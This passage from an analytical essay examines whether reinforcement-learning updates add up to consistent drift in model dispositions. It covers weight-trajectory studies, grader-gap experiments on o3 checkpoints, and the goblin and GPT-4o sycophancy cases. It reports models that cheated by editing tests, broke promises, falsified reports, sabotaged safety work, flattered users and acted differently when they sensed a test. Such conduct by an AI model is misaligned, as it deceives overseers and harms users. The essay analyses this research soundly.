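| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 67.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 79.6% | 85.6% | 85.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 83.7% | 87.0% | 88.5% | 50.4% |

Extending the line from step 100 to step 500 raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.0 points, and the results were close to those of real training. A direction that training found early was therefore still useful much later, which is better evidence for consistent drift than the straight lines are. However, most of the improvement had already happened by the predicted step 100, so the test covers only about the last quarter of it.

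The researchers also judged the predicted models by their accuracy. High accuracy doesn't prove that training would have reached the predicted weights, because moving further in a useful direction can raise accuracy even if the real run turned another way.

The predictions furthest ahead often failed. Real training stopped at step 500, so the predictions for step 1,000 can't be compared with an actual model, but two of the three in the table are far worse than those for step 500. For Qwen3-4B-Base, observing more of the run made the prediction for step 1,000 worse. Accuracy was 78.3% when RELEX used 50 steps and 50.9% when it used 125. If training had kept pushing the weights in the same direction with the same strength, more observations should have improved the estimate. Wei and colleagues suggest that the leading direction is more stable in some models than in others, and advise developers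 to choose the observation period separately for each model.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found straight lines much less reliable for prediction. They fitted a line to the first 10 checkpoints of a run and used it to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates in four models, the prediction's R² was below zero, meaning the average of the five later values would have been a better guess than the line.

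Their result contradicts RELEX less directly than it seems to. Wei and colleagues calculated R² on the same data they fitted their lines to, whereas a prediction of new data can miss by any amount. R² is also a demanding measure over only five checkpoints. If a coefficient rises by one unit per checkpoint, its five values have a variance of 2, so a prediction that stays one and a half checkpoints ahead has a negative R². A prediction could easily be that far ahead if the run was slowing down.

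The two groups also decomposed different things, although both call the result "rank-1". RELEX finds one direction for the whole path of a matrix. Chen, Qian and colleagues found the strongest pattern within the update at each checkpoint, and that pattern can change between checkpoints. Their method, NExt, trains a predictor on these patterns and uses it to extend the curved path. They report that this reduced the computation needed for training by about 37.5%. If so, part of the movement is predictable even though it doesn't follow a straight line.

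Both methods use single training runs with a consistent reward. A grader that always rewards correct answers to mathematics problems should push the model in a fairly steady direction, so some drift is expected. Neither experiment tests whether a push persists when training mixes unrelated environments.

### Movement that slows down

In longer runs, the weights seem to move less and less. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, over about 960 steps of reinforcement learning. Most of the change came within the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the distance from the starting weights levelled off. By then, constant drift would have covered 21% to 42% of its final distance, and a random walk 46% to 65%.

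The distance therefore flattens faster than either simple model predicts, possibly because the step size fell, the pushes weakened as the model improved, or later steps undid earlier ones. Training was still changing the models, however, and the share of weights that had changed by more than 1% grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to between 5% and 6% at step 960.

A study of pretraining offers a contrast in which the learning rate stayed constant. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, examined OpenCoder-1.5B while it learned to predict program code. This is not reinforcement learning, since there are no attempts and no grader, but its many small updates add up in the same way. The model's optimiser, of a type called Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps were independent, D of them would move a weight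 by about

learning rate × √D

In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved less than this. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they covered 65% of the predicted distance early in training and only 30% late in training. Successive steps partly cancelled, and increasingly so, as if the weights were confined to a shrinking region. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found a similar slowdown in the pretraining of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Over most of the range of intervals, the distance grew with the number of steps raised to a power of about 0.35 to 0.42, rather than the 0.5 of a square root.

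The same formula gives a rough check on GRPO. Hoy and colleagues used a version of Adam with a learning rate that fell from 0.00001 to zero over the run. If every weight of the Qwen model had moved by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step, the distance would have been about 25. Steps of the same size in independent directions would have given about 3.3. The measured distance peaked at about 1.1.

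Many of the weights hardly moved, which partly explains the low figure. After training on the puzzles, 88% of them had changed by no more than 0.00001. If only the other 12% had moved, independent steps would have produced a distance of about 1.1, and steps that always went in the same direction about 8.7. So most of the distance in this run could be noise, even though the model's accuracy on the puzzles more than tripled. The calculation assumes that the optimiser moved each active weight by the full learning rate, so it can't rule out substantial drift within the total.

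### Why distance does not measure a disposition

The total distance says little about any particular disposition. For a small movement, the change in a disposition score is approximately

sensitivity × distance × cosine of the angle

where the sensitivity is the change per unit of movement in the most effective direction, and the angle is between that direction and the actual movement. Measuring the distance leaves the other two factors unknown. In a space of 4 billion dimensions, a random movement has a typical cosine of only 0.000016. A movement of the same length in the most effective direction would change the score about 60,000 times as much.

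A drift also takes much longer to show up in total distance than in the disposition score. Suppose a constant push acts along one direction, and random pushes with a standard deviation 50 times as large act along every direction, including that one. Along that direction, drift overtakes the random movement after 2,500 steps, as in the earlier example. But total distance includes the noise from every direction, so with d directions, drift dominates the total only after 2,500 × d steps. That is 2.5 million steps for 1,000 directions, and about 10 trillion steps for 4 billion.

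A model's weights can follow the square-root law almost perfectly while one of its dispositions drifts steadily. If the weights in the evolution-strategies experiment had moved an extra 0.1 perpendicular to the rest of their movement, the final distance of 173 would have increased by only 0.00003.

In several experiments, the distance the weights moved did not track how much the model's behaviour changed. After training on the puzzles, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, but had changed the model's outputs on puzzles less, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.21, compared with 0.38 for GRPO.

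The long random movement was in directions that don't matter to the task in training, but it did affect other tasks. When Hoy and colleagues trained on mathematics, the model's outputs on chemistry questions shifted by a median KL divergence of 0.31 with evolution strategies and 0.01 with GRPO. After the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was down from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and up to 78.3% with GRPO.

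The compounding claim depends on transfer, so GRPO's small effect on other tasks is relevant to it. But transfer varied greatly between runs. After training on chemistry, the median shift on the reading task was 0.04, but the shift in one of the three GRPO runs was 4.4.

Reinforcement learning can also move the weights by similar distances but produce very different abilities. Runwal and colleagues applied it both to original models and to models that had first been trained further on mathematics, code and science. In Granite-3.3, it moved the weights by 0.04% of their overall size without the extra training and 0.03% with it. Reinforcement learning was much less effective without the extra training.

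In the code model, by contrast, weights kept moving while behaviour stayed the same. Wilam studied how well the model predicted tokens that Python's grammar determines, such as the colon that opens a loop. Most of these predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training. For each of 169 Python constructs, he also identified the 5% of neurons that responded to it most, and the membership of these sets kept changing until the end of training. Only 14% of the neurons in a typical set at the 4% mark were still in it at the last checkpoint. The weights of the responding neurons moved about as far as those of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, so distance could not have been used to identify them.

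Shiromani measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its weights move a given distance. His measure, leverage, is the change in the model's outputs, in KL divergence, divided by the average change from random weight movements of the same length.

| Stage of training | Leverage |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, over long intervals | about 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 5 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | about 400 to 1,500 |
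| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | about 400 to 23,000 |

A pure random walk, equally likely to go in any direction, would have a leverage of about 1. Reinforcement learning clearly doesn't move weights this way. But its steps need not have agreed with one another, because gradient noise is also concentrated in directions to which the outputs are sensitive. In pretraining, leverage was well above 1 over intervals of about 800 steps and fell to the random level on ordinary prose by about 30,000. In one released model, OLMo-2-1B, it stayed between 480 and 620 from step 200 to step 2,600 of reinforcement learning. That is compatible with a lasting direction, but the run may have been too short for the noise to spread out.

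The number format used to store weights can also affect how far they move. Some developers store weights only in a 16-bit format called bf16, which rounds off any change that is too small compared with the weight. Shiromani found that about 90% of the weights in a small Qwen model trained this way never moved at a learning rate of 0.000005. At that rate, a weight of 0.01 would not change even after 1,000 consecutive updates in the same direction, whereas the same updates could move a more precise copy of it by about 0.005. Rounding can therefore stop small updates from accumulating in many of the weights, which is an exception to the premise that the effects of updates persist.

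Leverage comes closer to measuring behaviour than distance does, but it combines every change in the outputs into one number, so more flattery and better arithmetic both raise it. To find out how much flattery itself has changed, researchers have to test for it at successive checkpoints.

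## Experiments that track a disposition through a training run

Reward-seeking is hard to test for, because a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one wherever the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believed about the grader and measuring how much its behaviour changed to match.

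### Two copies with opposite beliefs

For a single checkpoint, the method has five steps:

1. Choose two styles of code that work equally well, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. Have a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, papers and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers one style and another authority, such as the users, prefers the other.
3. Train a copy of the checkpoint to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.
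4. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare how often they use each style.

Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each authority. The documents described what the authorities reward but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

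The grader gap is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = log-odds of style A when the grader prefers A − log-odds of style A when the grader prefers B

Suppose a model uses style A in 73% of programs, a score of 1, and a belief about the grader moves the score by 1 toward whichever style the grader prefers. A copy that believes the grader prefers A then uses A 88% of the time (a score of 2), and a copy that believes the grader prefers the other style uses A 50% of the time (a score of 0). Subtracting one score from the other cancels the model's original preference for A and leaves a gap of 2. Half the gap is the disposition score for choosing the grader's preferred style when the model has no other reason to choose.

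The opposing authority is included because a belief about one authority spreads to others. In early trials without it, the researchers gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which European Union law favoured one style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model devoted to its users could likewise assume that they want whatever the grader wants. Documents that say the users disagree with the grader rule out that explanation.

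Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what it predicts the testers want.

### Checks on models with known dispositions

To validate the gap, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to favour the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified the authority each version was trained to favour. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users still leaned slightly toward the grader, but less than the original model did, so the training had moved the gap in the right direction.

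Højmark and colleagues ran a more independent check on two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The researchers measured how much more often each model built lists in a given way when the grader preferred it, averaged over the three opposing authorities. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood separately had the impression that the gpt-oss model had developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi had.

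The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the increase is evidence of transfer. Rewards for tampering with tests made the models more responsive to a belief about coding style. The document training also had side effects. After it, the gpt-oss cheater edited the test file no more often than the original model did (2% each). It still got an impossible test to pass more often, in 39% of attempts compared with 16%.

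### The grader gap in an o3 run

The main experiment used four evenly spaced checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model to improve its capabilities, without safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps among those three authorities stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

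The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a set in which the model makes a promise to a supervisor, but on a set about ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and the users more likely fell than rose.

Two further tests examined honesty instead of coding style. In one, the model can finish a coding task only with a particular tool, and a supervisor makes it promise never to use that tool. One copy of the model had trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had trained on documents with these roles swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with log-odds gaps calculated from the percentages.

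| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so nearly all of the difference came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. This would happen if the late checkpoint already expected graders to reward completion. The early checkpoint's rate fell well below its starting level under both beliefs, probably because documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general.

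In the other test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The difference between the beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. This test used the same finetuned copies as the promise test, so any chance effect of the finetuning would affect both results.

### Other explanations and a cheaper test that disagrees

Later checkpoints may follow the documents more only because they recall them better. The late checkpoint did mention the implanted preferences more often in its reasoning, even in answers of similar length. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. However, this filter discarded about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, so the comparison depends on few answers. Other checks on reasoning length and on how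 believable the checkpoints found the documents gave no sign of a different cause.

A more serious problem is that the less resource-intensive version of the test did not show the same rise. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not favour it consistently more. When the preferences were in the system and developer messages, which carry instructions from the model's operators, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. When they were in the user's message, the gap against the users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap against OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. On five other tests that mentioned or hinted at rewards in the prompt, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on one.

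Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompts give the wrong answer, because the late checkpoint reasons more about whether it is in a test. That checkpoint had also become somewhat worse at following instructions in general. Their conclusion is plausible, but part of their case assumes that reward-seeking should increase with training, which is the claim being tested. Their other arguments are stronger. A prompt that states a conflict openly invites suspicion that it is a test, and the document method recovered the right answer in most of the models with known dispositions. But the researchers say they had to revise the documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably.

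The post *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a prompt-based test that did show a trend. In a simple setting where hints about the reward conflict with a direct instruction, the model increasingly favored the hints as capabilities-focused training progressed. Its developers also saw reasoning about rewards increase when they gave more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, although they did not investigate this in depth. If the pattern is real, safety training may not prevent later capabilities training from increasing this reasoning again.

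### What four checkpoints can show

Under steady growth, the two middle checkpoints would show a third and two thirds of the total rise. If the rise were proportional to the square root of training time since the first checkpoint, they would show 58% and 82%. Reflection AI's equation allows a third shape, in which a rare disposition barely moves and then climbs quickly. Four averages can't reliably distinguish these shapes, especially since the trend differed between tasks and the paper gives no step counts. The promise test has only two checkpoints, so it can't show the shape of the growth.

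Measuring a disposition perfectly throughout one run would not distinguish drift from a random walk. The square-root law describes how far apart many runs end up, and a single random walk can rise almost steadily, just as a random walk in the weights can look like a straight line. A disposition that follows a random walk has a one-in-two chance of ending higher than it began and a one-in-eight chance of rising in three successive intervals.

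The researchers calculate a probability of 1.000 that the average gap between the grader and each other authority grew. This figure accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of answers. It shows that the late checkpoint differs from the early one, but the gap might have shrunk in a second training run. The researchers ran the o3 training only once, which they list as a limitation.

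The comparisons among the other authorities support consistent drift, but less strongly than they seem to. If the model's regard for each of the four authorities followed its own random walk, with steps of the same typical size, its regard for the grader would rise the most in one run out of four. A rise in regard for the grader raises all three grader gaps, so they are not three independent results. Redwood's two cheating models add some independent evidence, since their gaps also rose. Under a random walk, the gaps would rise in all three runs one time in eight. Consistent drift is therefore the better explanation, especially since there was a reason to expect this direction, but these results are weak support for a general rule about training.

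The choice of disposition also matters, because earlier work on the same o3 run had already reported that the model reasoned more and more about graders. The new study therefore confirmed a suspected trend with a better measure.

### Awareness of tests and graders

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that a situation is probably a test, and grader awareness when it takes into account that something will score its answer. Neither is reward-seeking unless the model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward.

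OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that reasoning of this kind increased during capabilities-focused training in o3 and newer models, across diverse environments. Between an early and a late o3 checkpoint, reasoning about the test itself increased, but more direct signs of reward-seeking hardly changed. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, both checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40%.

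Awareness of being tested can reduce the measured tendency to side with the grader. When the researchers stated the conflict in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points against its two opponents. When they added a short label that made the message look like part of a test, the gaps became −9 and −5 points. In some transcripts, the model guessed that the grader's preference was a trap and deliberately chose the other side.

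Anthropic has looked for grader awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study by the same researchers, cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. A monitor of the network's internal activity detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

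The 5% figure is a single measurement, so it does not show a trend. It suggests that training had some thoughts about the grader to strengthen, but it does not measure whether those thoughts coincided with higher reward.

A result on a later model, Claude Fable 5, addresses that question more directly. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others. This difference grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write out. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore seems to have helped the model earn reward, although disrupting almost any useful part of a network could have a similar effect.

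### How far reward hacking spread

The cheating models carried what they learned from one kind of coding task to another. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether the effects of pressure to cheat spread much further. They taught models facts about reward hacks during a pretraining stage, then trained them with reinforcement learning in environments where such hacks would work. The models reliably learned to exploit the rewards.

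Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the models also began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training. Some of this behaviour, such as attempts to sabotage safety work, had no obvious connection to passing tests. If each bad disposition had needed its own reward, they would have had little reason to appear together. The timing suggests that rewarding the hacks changed something the behaviours had in common.

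A few exploitable environments may therefore be enough to push a model towards a bad disposition, because they can reward behaviour that the model associates with it. In the earlier expression for the push in each environment, the reward for sabotage is zero but the transfer from hacking is nonzero.

The spread also depended on how the model interpreted its behaviour. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to do so later without the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this reduced the wider misbehaviour that came with reward hacking. Hacks evidently generalised less when the prompt requested them than when the model attempted them without permission. The number of times training rewards an action is therefore a poor guide to how widely it will affect the model's behaviour.

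This experiment measures how hacking spreads once a model has found it. The researchers gave the model knowledge of hacks in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would find them in ordinary training.

### Pressure toward good dispositions

The same mechanism should work for dispositions that developers want. Jagadeesh's group at OpenAI tested this by replacing 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement-learning run with conversations that a language model wrote to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about risks. The conversations covered 12 subject areas, such as medicine, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks for a quick firmware update across 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter before a VIP visit, and a good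 answer recommends a safer alternative.

The researchers trained a comparison model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on standard data alone. They also varied what went into the 5%.

| Content of the 5% | What it rewarded | Result against the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 subject areas | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points over all 53 |
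| Health and science removed | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19 |
| All 12 subject areas | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 representative evaluations |

The health-only run is the clearest test of transfer. On coding tasks that the model could not solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, although the altered part of its training data contained only conversations about health. The run that rewarded general helpfulness used the same conversations as the main run but had a different result, so subject matter alone does not explain the main run's result. The difference must come from what the grader rewarded or from chance differences between runs.

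The statistical tests do not cover that last possibility, because they measure variation between answers. The 53 evaluations are also not independent. The researchers found that scores on different alignment tests tend to move together across models, so one lucky movement could improve many scores at once. The pattern across runs is better evidence. Three runs with beneficial rewards all improved, while the run with generic rewards stayed close to the comparison model, so an unusually poor comparison model is an unlikely explanation.

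Some of the gain came from more frequent refusals. The main model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Among questions that both models answered, the new training still improved results on 19 of 20 evaluations.

It is less clear which disposition the training strengthened. A model would score better on tests of honesty if it had become more honest, but also if it had become better at guessing that graders reward honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues examined a related possibility, that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. On 16 evaluations built from real usage, the beneficial model scored higher on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Real prompts make a test harder to recognise, but the model could still be aiming at an imagined grader. Contrastive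 finetuning of the two models would test this more directly.

The study also offers evidence on whether the effects of training persist. The researchers began health conversations with instructions to give bad medical advice. The comparison model's average score fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the beneficial model's fell by 0.12. Both models responded about equally to instructions to be careful and helpful.

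In another test, they finetuned models to give unsafe medical advice. A general measure of alignment fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the beneficial model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the beneficial rewards, since any long reinforcement-learning run might have made the model harder to change. If so, a bad disposition established by training would also be harder to change.

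### Varying only the agreement between environments

None of these studies varied how much the environments agreed while holding everything else constant. The health-only run came closest, but it reduced the variety of subjects without adding any environment that pushed the other way.

A direct test might use 20 environments, each of which either rewards or penalises the same harmless habit by the same small amount. In one version all 20 reward it, in another 15 do, and in a third only 10 do. The prompts, the number of steps and the size of each update stay the same. Suppose each update moves the disposition score by 0.001, updates transfer fully between environments, and training lasts 2,000 steps. The expected movement is 2 when all the environments reward the habit, 1 when 15 do, and 0 when they are evenly divided. If the measured movement shrank by less than this as disagreement grew,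 the model would probably be learning a separate habit for each environment.

One run of each version would not be enough. With a random part of 0.05 per step, as in the earlier example, runs of the same version would typically end 2.2 points away from their average. Researchers would need about ten runs of each version for the difference between full agreement and an even split to be twice its standard error. They could afford this on small models, but a developer would not do ten runs on the scale of o3 for research alone.

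The researchers would also have to name the dispositions before training and report all of them. If they tracked 40 dispositions that each followed an independent random walk, about 20 would rise, and the one that rose most would typically finish about 2.2 standard deviations above its starting point. If they reported only that one, it would look like convincing evidence of consistent drift.

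## Habits traced to rewards in released models

Developers have traced a few habits of released models to particular rewards. These cases come from ordinary training at full scale, where nobody planted the habit or meant to study it. But people investigated these habits only because they had already grown, so the cases are limited evidence about training in general.

### The creature words

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for a check for verbal tics to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming. For such rare words, they correspond to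 rises of about 1.0 and 0.4 in the disposition score.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later. Much of it came from users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's several personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. Nerdy's instructions were to use playful language, which explained part of the gap. But mentions also seemed to be rising from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

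OpenAI's researchers compared attempts at the same task with and without creature words. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the attempts with creature words.

### Agreement in sign

The compounding claim depends on whether the pushes agree in direction, which the 76.2% figure measures. If the reward did not favor creature words, the difference would be positive in about half of the datasets by chance. OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets, but a share that rounds to 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 of them positive. Chance alone would make 16 or more of 21 positive about 1.3% of the time. Because the researchers picked this signal from among others, chance is a little more plausible than that, but it is still a poor explanation.

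The percentage gives no information about the size of each push. If a is the average gain in the datasets where creature words scored higher and b is the average loss in the rest, the average push over datasets in equal use is proportional to

0.762a − 0.238b

This is positive unless the losses are more than 3.2 times as large as the gains. If gains and losses are equal in size, they partly cancel and about half of the push remains. OpenAI published neither a nor b. It says model behaviour comes from "many small incentives", but also that it gave "particularly high rewards" to creature metaphors. So the case is good evidence that a consistent reward can add up in a released model, but not that the reward was slight.

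The datasets also shared a reward signal. They agree because one grader had the same bias on different tasks, so their agreement is not evidence that unrelated graders would have rewarded the same words.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. To test for transfer, it tracked how often creature words appeared over the course of training in samples with and without that prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For a rare word, equal proportional rises mean equal rises in the disposition score, so the updates seem to have transferred almost completely. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether something else was raising both rates.

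The rise in "goblin" mentions varied widely among ChatGPT's users. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. The table adds the approximate change in the disposition score.

| Personality | Change in mentions | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | +3.7 |
| Quirky | +737% | +2.1 |
| Friendly | +265% | +1.3 |
| Default | +64% | +0.5 |

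In the Efficient and Professional personalities, mentions fell.

The Default score rose only about 13% as much as the Nerdy score. OpenAI doesn't explain why this differs from the training samples. The samples may have used the same tasks with and without the Nerdy prompt, whereas people who choose different personalities probably ask about different things. Other parts of training may also have weakened the habit where nobody asked for playfulness. Either way, the order of the personalities suggests that the habit transferred best to prompts that resembled the one used with the reward.

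### From outputs to later training data

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became much rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. The drop doesn't show that the model had lost the habit, because mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy's users had just started getting responses like everyone else's.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

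OpenAI explains the persistence of the habit by a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word in more of its attempts.
4. Developers reuse some of these attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model that learns from the examples uses the word more readily.

When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

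In this loop, a habit builds up during one training run and then carries over to a new model through reused outputs. Removing the reward stops the reinforcement within a run, but the new model can still learn the habit from those outputs even if none of its own rewards favour it, so a developer has to clean the data as well.

Suppose a word starts in 0.1% of answers, and reinforcement learning raises its log-odds by 1 in each generation of models. If every generation starts from clean data, each ends with the word in about 0.27% of answers, but if each starts at the rate its predecessor reached, the third ends at about 2%. The rise could be faster if developers reuse only high-scoring attempts as training examples and attempts containing the word tend to score higher, because the word would then be more common in the examples than in the model's attempts.

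Carry-over would preserve a chance movement as well as a consistent one, and a feedback loop can even amplify chance movements. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9 during 600 steps of GRPO, without telling it what to reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, one talked like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and its loop runs through the scores instead of the training data. But it shows why a loop alone can't explain the drift toward goblins, which got its direction from the Nerdy reward.

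OpenAI had removed neither the old outputs nor the reward when GPT-5.5's training began, so it is unclear how much of the model's habit came from the old outputs and how much from the same reward. Two more training runs would separate the causes, one with the reward but filtered data and the other with the old data but no reward.

Models' habits may also reach later models more slowly, through public text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a 2026 review, describes evidence that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. It also cites an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Models later trained on such text, including those from other companies, could pick up the same preferences.

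### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for a more serious habit. The update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal,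 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Users' approval is a reward signal with a known bias. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such habits, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the study's experiments, with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, but they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. If thumbs-up ratings reflect the same preference, they will favour flattery on many different subjects, as consistent drift requires.

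OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if they liked being flattered. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

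By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, the model's flattery was clearly a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI did not train the flattery away, the quick recovery does not show how easily further training could have reversed the habit.

### One changed signal or many small pushes

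A change in the mix of rewards can make training encourage a habit it previously discouraged. In an invented example, flattering answers score 0.10 below plain ones on the combined reward, and three planned changes would each raise their score by 0.04. With only one of the changes, flattering answers still score 0.06 below plain ones, so training continues to discourage them, and testing each change separately would show no growth in flattery. With all three, flattering answers score 0.02 above plain ones, and each update makes them more common on average.

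In this example, the new mix of signals determines which direction the model moves, and the thousands of updates determine how far. OpenAI's account fits this pattern, but the company didn't publish the weights of its signals or show how flattery grew during training, so the account doesn't establish that each update pushed the model only slightly toward flattery.

Reports from outside OpenAI suggest ChatGPT's flattery problem began before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, date one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with flattery.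 The April update introduced the thumbs-up signal, so that signal can't have caused flattery in the earlier version.

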